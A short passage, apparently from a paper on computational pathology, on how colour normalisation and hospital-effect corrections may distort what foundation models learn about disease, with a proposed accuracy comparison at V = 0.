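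Colour normalisation may cause similar damage. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional methods measurably change the features of even those foundation models that are robust to staining, which suggests that the methods alter more than colour. In Vardi and colleagues' tests on patches, two such methods lowered accuracy in every lung cancer comparison and raised it in every kidney cancer comparison.

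Comparing accuracy with and without a correction at V = 0 would distinguish between these explanations better than averaging over all levels. At V = 0, the diagnosis can't be predicted from the hospital, so a consistent loss of accuracy would mean that the correction had damaged information about the disease itself.
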